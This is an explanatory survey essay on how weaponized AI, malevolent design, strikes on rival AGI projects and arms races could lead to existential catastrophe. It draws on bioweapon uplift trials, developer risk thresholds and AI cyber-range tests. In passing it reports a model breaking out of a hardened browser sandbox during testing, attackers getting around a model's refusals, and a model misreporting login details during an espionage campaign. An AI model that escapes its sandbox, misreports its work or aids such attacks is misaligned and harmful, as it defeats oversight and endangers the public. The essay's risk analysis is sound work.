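# Weaponized AI, Malevolent Design, Strikes on AGI Projects and AI Arms Races as Routes to Existential Catastrophe

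## The four routes and what counts as an existential catastrophe

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The best-known argument for taking this risk seriously is that a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains, might pursue goals nobody wanted it to have. But people could also cause an existential catastrophe by using less capable AI or by fighting over AI. Four possible routes are AI weapons, malevolent design, attacks on rival AI projects, and AI arms races.

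AI can serve as a weapon, steer weapons, or help people make them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers in 2022 changed a system for designing non-toxic drugs so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any previously known.

Someone could also build or alter an AI to pursue harmful goals. The motive already exists. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. Its goal, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, was to bring about the end of the world, but it had no AI that it could give that goal to.

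A state might attack a rival's project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans), and the fighting could turn nuclear. No state has done this. The nearest precedent is a proposed attack on the Soviet Union while it was developing nuclear weapons. According to the forum post *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, John von Neumann and Bertrand Russell favoured striking first, but American leaders balked at the toll and the attack never happened.

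Finally, a race to develop or deploy AI first can push companies and states to take risks they would otherwise refuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give a small example. An Uber self-driving car that hit and killed someone in early 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars.

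*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) sets out the standard superintelligence argument in steps. First, it is possible to build an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a lead large enough to dominate all rivals (Vold and Harris use the phrase a little more loosely). Second, people may be unable to control such a system. Third, a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so an uncontrollable AI could have goals that conflict with human values. Fourth, almost any final goal is easier to reach with more resources, so the system is likely to seek them, including resources that people need to survive. People could therefore build an AI that threatens humanity's existence without anyone intending harm.

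That argument depends on misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. A weapon, a malevolent AI or a war over AGI can cause a catastrophe without misalignment. The AI may do what its owners want, and in a war over AGI it may do nothing. Races are harder to classify because they make both war and misalignment more likely.

The four routes require very different levels of AI capability. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still treat AGI as a future development as of October 2026, though many now expect it within a decade and a few researchers maintain that it has arrived. AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building new AI. Weaponized AI and AI arms races do not require AGI, and a strike on a rival's project requires only that a government believe the rival is close to it. Malevolent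 AI requires the most capability, because a system that could end humanity on its own would need powers close to those assumed in the superintelligence argument.

### Existential and global catastrophe

Bostrom, in a 2013 paper that Vold and Harris summarize, sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and severity (how badly). Existential risks are the most extreme on both measures, affecting all or almost all future generations and bringing death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. A global catastrophe, such as a large pandemic or the thinning of the ozone layer, is less extreme on one of the two. Humanity could recover from a global catastrophe but not from an existential one.

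Whether a catastrophe is existential therefore depends on more than the death toll. A war that killed billions but left survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A seizure of power that killed few people might be existential if it could never be undone and cut off most of what humanity could have achieved.

Sources draw the line in different places. Hendrycks and colleagues count a permanent dystopia as existential. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, acknowledge that philosophers use this wider sense, but propose reserving the term for extinction because the public debate is mostly about extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, use "global catastrophe" to mean extinction or the end of civilization, a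 much higher threshold than usual. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts a risk as "catastrophic" from several million deaths upward and treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic risks.

The choice of definition affects which outcomes of the four routes count as existential catastrophes. If a group used an obedient AI to impose a permanent tyranny, that would be an existential catastrophe on the wide definition but not on the narrow one. Swoboda and colleagues complain that writers on both sides blur "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential". They have a point, but they are a little hard on Hendrycks and his co-authors, whose introduction does describe existential risks as catastrophes from which humanity could not recover.

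### Direct and indirect risk

A catastrophe can end humanity by killing everyone directly, or by removing people's ability to carry on over a longer period. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg made this distinction explicit in a 2020 paper on defences against extinction. Their examples of direct catastrophes are a gamma-ray burst that strikes the whole planet and a deadly toxin that spreads through the atmosphere in large enough amounts to kill everyone. Vold and Harris say that a direct risk has to be able to reach everyone.

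Nuclear war is the usual example of the indirect kind. The explosions would not reach everyone, but ruined land and scarce food would endanger the survivors. Experts consider extinction by that path fairly unlikely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes an AI arms race between two nuclear states that raises the chance of a first strike, after which nuclear winter could bring widespread famine. AI is a "risk factor" in this scenario because it makes another disaster more likely.

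Vold and Harris judge nearly every AI scenario to be indirect, but they combine the question of whether the catastrophe itself would kill everyone with the question of whether AI would do the killing. An engineered virus that reached every human would be direct in Cotton-Barratt's sense, but the AI that helped design it would be, in Vold and Harris's phrase, "just one link in the causal chain". A war over AGI is indirect on both counts. So is an AI race, which harms people only through the accidents, weapons or wars it encourages.

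Malevolent AI is the most likely candidate for a direct risk on both counts, because its makers could give it the goal of killing everyone. Even here, researchers apply the word "direct" differently. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg use it when a powerful AI wipes people out to prevent interference with its objectives. Vold and Harris class the ordinary superintelligence scenarios as indirect, because people in those scenarios die as a side effect of what the system is doing.

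### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe divide risks by their cause. Accident risk comes from systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse risk comes from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, taken by the engineer or the attacker, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that much of the danger may arise earlier. They therefore add structural risk, which comes from how a technology changes the situation in which people and states act.

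Their example is a disputed but prominent reading of 1914, in which Europe's interlocking railway schedules forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. This helped to bring on a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. To test whether a cause was structural, one can imagine that a single person had behaved differently. The cause was structural if the risk would stay about the same, and an accident or misuse if most of the risk would disappear.

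Malevolent AI is easily classed as misuse. Weaponized AI can fall into any of the three categories: a terrorist's AI-designed pathogen is misuse, an autonomous weapon that malfunctions is an accident, and surveillance that lets one state find another's hidden missile submarines is a structural danger even if nobody fires. An AI arms race is a structural danger, although the event that kills people may look like an accident, as the Uber crash did.

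An attack on a rival's project is harder to classify. Vold and Harris treat it as structural. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* classes war as misuse, including war that grows out of competition over AGI, and rates its severity high and its plausibility moderate. Misuse seems the wrong category, because the fighting need not involve any AI and the government that starts it may sincerely believe it is defending itself.

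The boundaries between categories are unclear in other places too. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that structural risks overlap with accidents and misuse, and that a category for risks where structure is "especially important" would be vague. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader takes the post to mean that much of the danger comes from negligent but unintended harm, which would fall somewhere between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Whichever term is used, a developer who knowingly skips a safety test to keep up with a competitor is typical of a race and does not fit well into either category.

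### How the literature groups the routes

Vold and Harris name three reasons for concern: the control problem, an AI race, and the weaponization of AI. Under weaponization they include malicious people, an AI that itself turns malicious, and lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without human intervention. They group these threats because most of them assume malicious intent, and because people can weaponize many technologies, not just AI. They place attacks on competitors under the AI race, reasoning that merely believing an adversary is about to gain technological dominance gives a government a motive for aggression.

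Hendrycks and colleagues use four categories and match each with a type of cause. Malicious use is intentional, the AI race is environmental or structural, organizational risks are accidental, and rogue AIs (systems that escape human control) are internal, meaning the danger comes from the AI itself. They place bioterrorism under malicious use, but autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare under the AI race because, on their account, militaries adopt these under competitive pressure.

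Turchin and Denkenberger come closest to listing all four routes. Their table classifies AI disasters by the power of the AI system and by whose agency causes them. It has cells for AI weapons, AI aligned with malevolent humans, and harmful interaction among several parties, with an arms race as the example, but none for a state's attack on a rival's AGI project.

| Route | Vold and Harris | Hendrycks and colleagues | Turchin and Denkenberger |
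|---|---|---|---|
| AI as or for weapons | Weaponization; threats to nuclear deterrence come under races | Malicious use (bioweapons); AI race (autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare) | Human terror |
| Malevolent AI | Weaponization | Malicious use | AI aligned with malevolent humans |
| Attack on a rival's AGI project | AI race | No category of its own; closest to AI race | No cell |
| Race | AI race | AI race | Interaction of agents; humans "rationally" taking risks |

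Other classifications divide the dangers differently. Swoboda and colleagues use two pathways, one for accidents and misuse and one for misaligned goals, which leaves no obvious place for war over AGI. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, lists three: AI in warfare and military escalation, AI that speeds up other dangerous sciences, and loss of control over AGI, which it describes as the most directly linked to extinction. Chin reviewed more than a dozen such schemes and calls the choice of categories "fairly subjective". The four routes are a selection of dangers that depend on what people decide to do, not an agreed taxonomy.

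### Preemptive and preventive strikes

A state strikes preemptively when it believes the other side is about to attack, and preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Writers on AI often call preventive strikes preemptive. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence proposal in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. It calls this "preemptive sabotage", though the rival need not be preparing an attack. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* likewise asks whether a leading power would launch a "pre-emptive strike" to keep its position against a challenger close to AGI, which is a clear case of prevention.

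The two decisions rest on different evidence. A government that fears an imminent attack can look for forces on alert, and the other side can calm it by standing them down. A government considering prevention acts on a forecast of relative power. That forecast is poor for AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. A rival also cannot easily offer reassurance without giving up the project.

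AI could lead to both preemptive and preventive strikes. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that if AI helped one state find another's submarines and missiles, even defensively minded governments would feel pressure to escalate preemptively in a crisis. An AGI project gives rival states a motive for a preventive strike. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that nuclear powers close to hair-trigger alert would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of such a strike seriously. A state that thought one was coming might then strike first, which would be preemptive in the strict sense.

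## AI help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons

To cause mass harm, an attacker needs the intent, knowledge, materials and practical skill to make a working weapon, and must then release it. Defences such as police, vaccines or a security team watching a network must then fail.

The chance of a completed attack is the product of the chances of getting past each step, given that the attacker has reached it. AI can therefore make a large difference only at steps where attackers usually fail. Perfect help with a step that 80% of attackers already get past raises the overall chance by a quarter, while perfect help with a step that only 1% get past could raise it a hundredfold. Much of the disagreement about AI and weapons is about which step stops attackers today.

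AI most obviously helps with knowledge. A chatbot can find, explain and combine information, and suggest what went wrong when something fails, which partly makes up for a lack of practical skill. It helps much less with materials and release. The drug-design system that researchers rewarded for toxicity produced only a list of molecules, and someone would still have had to make one. For cyber attacks, however, the materials are mostly computers and network access, and an AI agent (a system that takes many actions in a row without a person directing each one) can do the practical work itself.

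According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project, bought materials for one, run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent, or released a pathogen.

Biological weapons pose a greater risk of global catastrophe than chemical ones. A chemical agent harms only the people it reaches, as Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas did, while a contagious pathogen can spread far beyond where it was released. It is far from obvious, though, that any pandemic could kill everyone.

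### Many attackers with small chances

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with AI help than with other tools alone. The comparison matters because anyone can already use search engines, textbooks and videos.

Even a small uplift could be important if many people get it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people would like to carry out an attack and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. If their attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each person's chance and N is the number of people. This is about 1% a year. If AI raised each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, the yearly chance of at least one success would be about 9.5%, even though each attacker would still almost certainly fail.

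| Would-be attackers (illustrative) | Yearly chance for each | At least one success in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Real attackers would not be independent, because they would use the same few AI models, face the same controls on materials and run into the same defences. Assuming independence therefore overstates how often at least one attack succeeds and understates how bad the worst years would be. Suppose safeguards stop every attacker in nine years out of ten, but fail in the tenth, when each of the 1,000 attackers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The average chance per attacker is still 1 in 10,000. The yearly chance of at least one success falls from 9.5% to 6.3%, but the chance of two or more in the same year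 rises from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

The number of attackers matters even more, as the bottom half of the table shows, and the 1,000 used here is a made-up figure. AI might also change how many people try. A chatbot that makes the project look feasible could tempt more people, and a company that reports suspicious users to the police could deter some.

The calculation also treats all attackers alike. A single well-staffed programme with a 1 in 100 yearly chance would add as much risk as 1,000 amateurs at 1 in 100,000 each. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays a Guardian report, says experts see a more immediate danger in AI helping organisations that already have the resources for such work. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, says there that AI amplifies existing expertise but does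 not remove the need for it. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but governments have to rely mostly on deterrence against a state programme, according to a policy analysis summarized in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026).

### Uplift in the laboratory

The most direct evidence on novices comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.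 Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% interval on the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

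Some of the smaller results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis designed after the fact, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have no effect or even lower the chance of success.

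If an uplift of 1.4 applied to the whole chain, the invented 1% yearly risk would rise to 1.4%, or to 2.6% at the top of the interval, far less than the tenfold increase in the illustration. Uplift could in principle compound from one task to the next, but the same model's estimate of uplift for the three core tasks was only about 1.3.

The trial cannot settle the matter for newer models, because the participants used mid-2025 systems, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived only in its last weeks. It was also too small. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group would finish, but far fewer people succeeded, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants were also not practised users, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

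Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, and participants did not have to acquire materials or set up. The researchers also simplified some tasks and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), suggests that bad advice held the novices back, along with poor manual skill. It used notebooks and chat transcripts from the trial and focused on a task in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. In the original coding, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had chosen the right pieces, yet only 12 succeeded, which looked like a failure of manual skill. But many had also requested wrong pieces and then used those instead. By the new count,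 only 29 people used both the right pieces and a workable method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they expect future trials could show more uplift. That seems right, although 17 of the 29 people who made the correct choices still failed.

Uplift is much larger when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them. This suggests that novices are held back partly because they don't know what to ask for, which would matter less if the AI did more of the planning.

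The British government has made a stronger claim about physical work. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 announcement of the first Frontier AI Trends Report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said the report had found that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. That is hard to reconcile with the trial's main result, but it fits the smaller ones.

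### The developers' own thresholds

AI companies test their models before release and compare the results with thresholds in their safety policies. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to the policy summary in the notes *CB Threat Models*, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain, and then deploy, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and requires much greater capabilities.

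Anthropic's 2026 judgements place its strongest models between CB-1 and CB-2. In June it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that the model did not cross CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it also treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and it later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

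A company that treats a model as having CB-1 capabilities is deciding which protections to apply, and may still doubt that the model would enable a novice to complete the laboratory work. The CB-1 judgements therefore do not contradict Hong and colleagues, but they do show that Anthropic no longer thinks it can rule out the danger.

Anthropic has reworded the CB-2 threshold, and on its face the new wording is harder to meet, so the finding that no model has crossed it is less reassuring than it was. The threshold used to describe help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this change a clarification.

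Anthropic also makes the judgement itself, about products it wants to sell. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on the later Claude Mythos 5.1, points out that the CB-2 finding depends heavily on tests that need human participants. Such tests are slow, and a company may release several models in the time one test takes.

Known cases of misuse provide little evidence either way. According to Digi24, Anthropic reported in September that researchers in unnamed countries had tried, in five cases, to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some found ways around Claude's refusals. But legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the requests alone do not show what these people intended. The suspects in an alleged plot in India to make a toxin consulted chatbots, but it is unclear whether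 the answers helped them.

### Cyber attacks by AI agents

The evidence of AI capability is much stronger for cyber attacks, and includes real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to try to spy on about thirty organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding login details that did not work. The main account is Anthropic's own, which makes it hard for outsiders to check.

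The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the same ability under controlled conditions by having models attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", is a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete success, in April 2026. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had doubled the success rate and had also solved "Cooling Tower", a range that involves the kind of equipment that runs industrial plants.

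| Test | Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
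| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The spring cyber ranges were easy targets because nobody defended them and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access to them.

In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, at all levels of severity, without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It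 also discovered and used two unknown flaws during an evaluation meant to measure its skill with known ones.

OpenAI released Astra two days later with extra safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring as further safeguards.

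AISI's December result independently supports the Critical label. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median run at 15.4 hours and $168. It also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges.

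The test conditions still favoured the models in some ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards, the network had automated protection but no people responding to alarms, and one standard set of Windows defences was off for technical reasons. AISI also mistakenly gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

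The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI's own forecast missed badly, so it would be unwise to assume that the remaining obstacles will last long.

### From disruption to catastrophe

Most cyber attacks steal data or stop services. Engadget reports that some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. This is serious for people who depend on those services, but it is far less harmful than a global catastrophe that kills millions.

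An attack would first have to reach the equipment that controls power, water or other necessities. Yeni Safak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that in January 2026 attackers used Claude against a Mexican water utility and found its monitoring interfaces, but failed to breach the operational controls. The study, by the cybersecurity company Frenos, found that three leading commercial models produced workable plans against water and power systems about nine times in ten. The plans were only on paper, and Frenos concedes that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, so "workable" overstates how usable some of them were.

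The damage would also have to be widespread. AI could make the most difference here, because copying software is much easier than finding more skilled hackers. At the median cost in AISI's December test, running the same attack against 1,000 networks would take about $170,000 of computing. Many of those attempts would fail, because real networks differ and some have alert defenders. But a group that could once attack a few utilities at a time might be able to attack hundreds.

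Making the disruption last is probably the hardest condition to meet. People survive a blackout of a few days, but they might not survive months without electricity, clean water and deliveries of food and medicine. To cause an outage that long, an attacker would have to destroy machinery that takes a long time to replace, or keep breaking systems faster than engineers can restore them. Engineers can also disconnect networks and run some equipment by hand. AISI's ranges end when the model takes control, so they don't measure recovery.

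Official forecasts concern events smaller than an existential catastrophe. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the NCSC considers it highly likely that British infrastructure will be hit before 2028 by ransomware attacks using AI-powered malware, which lock up systems until the victim pays. Ransomware gangs want money, so they have no interest in a collapse that would leave nobody to pay them.

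A cyber attack is therefore more plausible as an indirect risk. It could prolong a pandemic by crippling hospitals, or interfere with nuclear command systems and help start a war.

### Skill, materials and defenders

Sceptics about AI and biological weapons usually first cite tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from experience and find hard to write down. The laboratory trial gives them some support. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show good technique.

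Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, answer that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They say a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, and that these are common: American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

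The trial supports them only in part. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks, which was better than the researchers had expected. But 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and no need to hide what they were doing. The number of graduates is also a problem for the argument. If so many people already have the basic skills and almost none of them attack anyone, then lack of intent prevents most attacks, and uplift in skill matters mainly for the rare person who already intends to attack.

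Materials are a stronger barrier, since no chatbot can supply them. Governments can restrict access to them without regulating AI. New American rules for ordering synthetic DNA drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a report in Science listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Such controls do least against people who already work in laboratories or for governments, the same people whose expertise Lentzos expects AI to amplify.

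Sceptics also argue that defenders have AI too. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider existing measures against AI-designed biological weapons sufficient. Others want more safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's work includes using AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines.

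Defenders are better placed in cybersecurity than they first appear. A software company can run the same model an attacker would use on its own code before release, and one correction then protects everyone who installs it. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders later. But defenders keep this advantage only if they fix flaws quickly. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, and to take offline any old systems that they cannot update or monitor. Haigh admits that none of this advice is new, so many organisations have presumably failed to follow it for years.

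Defenders may not have long to catch up. AISI expects that models with openly available weights, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards, could have comparable cyber abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Defenders have even less leeway against biological threats, because they cannot send out a vaccine like a software update. Someone has to develop, test, manufacture and administer it while the disease is spreading.

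## Autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear forces

A commander may decide when to launch an autonomous weapon and which area it searches, but the weapon then selects its targets without human approval. Vold and Harris note that some such weapons already exist, although people still direct much of what they do. Governments have discussed limits on them in United Nations talks in Geneva since 2014, and many campaigners want a ban. Much of the debate is about whether armies can use these weapons without hitting civilians, and who is responsible when one kills the wrong person.

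One argument that autonomous weapons could lead to an existential catastrophe is that they make war easier to start. Another is that they could kill enormous numbers of people, either under orders or after humans lose control of them.

### Cheaper wars and runaway drones

A government that sends machines to fight loses fewer of its own soldiers, so it may go to war where it would otherwise have negotiated. This would lead to an existential catastrophe only if one of the extra wars were very large. Vold and Harris describe a chain of events that runs through political disruption, failing states and mass murder. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* describes a more direct link, in which a war between great powers could push them to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to spend more on inventing worse ones.

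The argument is weakest for wars between nuclear powers, which matter most here, because drones may save the attacker's soldiers but do not protect its cities. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even AGI-controlled drone swarms would not make it safe to invade a country that could wipe out some of the invader's cities in return. Wars that risk fewer of the attacker's soldiers are therefore more likely to be attacks on weak states, or limited clashes between strong ones.

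A limited clash could still escalate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that autonomous weapons could cause havoc without obviously crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim felt driven to threaten or use military force to stop them. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns in the Perry World House collection of a "flash war", the military equivalent of the stock market's 2010 "flash crash", in which automated systems on each side would react to the other's moves and do serious damage before anyone could step in. A flash war would turn nuclear only if leaders answered the damage with nuclear weapons or if the automated systems controlled some.

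Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has described the loss-of-control version, in which drones carrying explosives somehow learn to operate independently of their human controllers and go on to destroy humanity. Vold and Harris reply that everything depends on how the drones become independent. If someone has hacked them, this is a case of malicious use. If a malfunction leads the system to improve itself rapidly and develop harmful goals, the scenario repeats the superintelligence argument.

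They leave out a more mundane possibility, in which a large fleet malfunctions and attacks the wrong people without becoming smarter. That could be a massacre, but the drones would soon need new batteries and explosives, and people would hide from them or shoot them down. An army that set out to kill huge numbers of people could keep its fleet supplied for longer. It would still need enough drones to reach every inhabited place, and *Against racing to AGI* cites slow progress in robotics as a reason to doubt that AI will soon make such rapid manufacturing possible.

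Vold and Harris conclude that any existential risk from autonomous weapons is indirect. That seems right for any fleet that people could build soon. The weapons could start or worsen a war, but something else would have to kill the survivors.

### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

AI could also make nuclear war more likely without any autonomous weapons. Countries protect their second-strike capability by hiding nuclear weapons, mostly in submarines and on mobile land-based launchers. AI could help an enemy find them by analysing surveillance data and guiding underwater drones. If the enemy could find and destroy them all at once, a nuclear first strike would no longer be suicidal.

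It would have to find very nearly all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 50 hidden launchers and an attacker has the same independent chance, p, of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 50 is then p^50.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 50 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 |

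Even an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher should expect two or three to survive, and each survivor could destroy at least one city. In reality the chances would be correlated, since a breakthrough in detecting submarines might expose a whole fleet and a good decoy might protect one. The attacker could practise tracking launchers in peacetime but could never rehearse the full attack.

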